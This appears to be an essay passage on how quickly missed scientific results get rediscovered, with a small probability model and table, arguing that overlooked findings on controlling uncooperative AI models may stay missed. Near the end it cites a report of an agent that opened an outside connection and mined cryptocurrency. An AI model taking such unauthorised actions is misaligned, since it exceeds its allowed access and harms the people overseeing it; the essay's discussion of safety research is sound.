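The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal for scientists to make the same discovery independently. If so, a missed result may soon turn up again. The two 2013 papers on fooling neural networks are one example, and Anthropic and OpenAI recently found weaknesses in cryptography separately. This is reassuring, but lists of repeated discoveries, like lists of sleeping beauties, leave out findings that people missed and never made again.

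How soon a result turns up again depends on how many people are looking. Suppose that n groups work on a question and that each would find the result at an average rate of λ times a year. If they work independently, the average wait is 1/(nλ) years, and the chance that at least one group finds it within T years is

1 − e^(−nλT).

The table assumes that each group would take ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and that a company will deploy the system in six months.

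| Groups | Average wait | Chance of rediscovery before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 months | 92% |
| 10 | 1 year | 39% |
| 2 | 5 years | 10% |

The main machine learning conferences publish far more safety papers on interpretability than on deception or control. Someone would probably soon rediscover a missed interpretability result, wasting some effort, but a missed result about controlling an uncooperative model could stay missed for years. The wait would be longer than the formula suggests if the groups read the same papers and use the same methods, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

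Most researchers also lack the resources to reproduce some results. Only a team that trains agents on a large scale and records their network traffic could have repeated the ROME finding, which rules out a university group with a few processors.

When a warning is missed, people may rediscover it only because the harm happens again. The evidence about babies' sleeping positions kept growing because babies kept dying. Alibaba reported on page 15 of a paper that its agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency. Another company that misses that page could find out about the risk from its own agent's behavior, but by then the agent may have done something worse.
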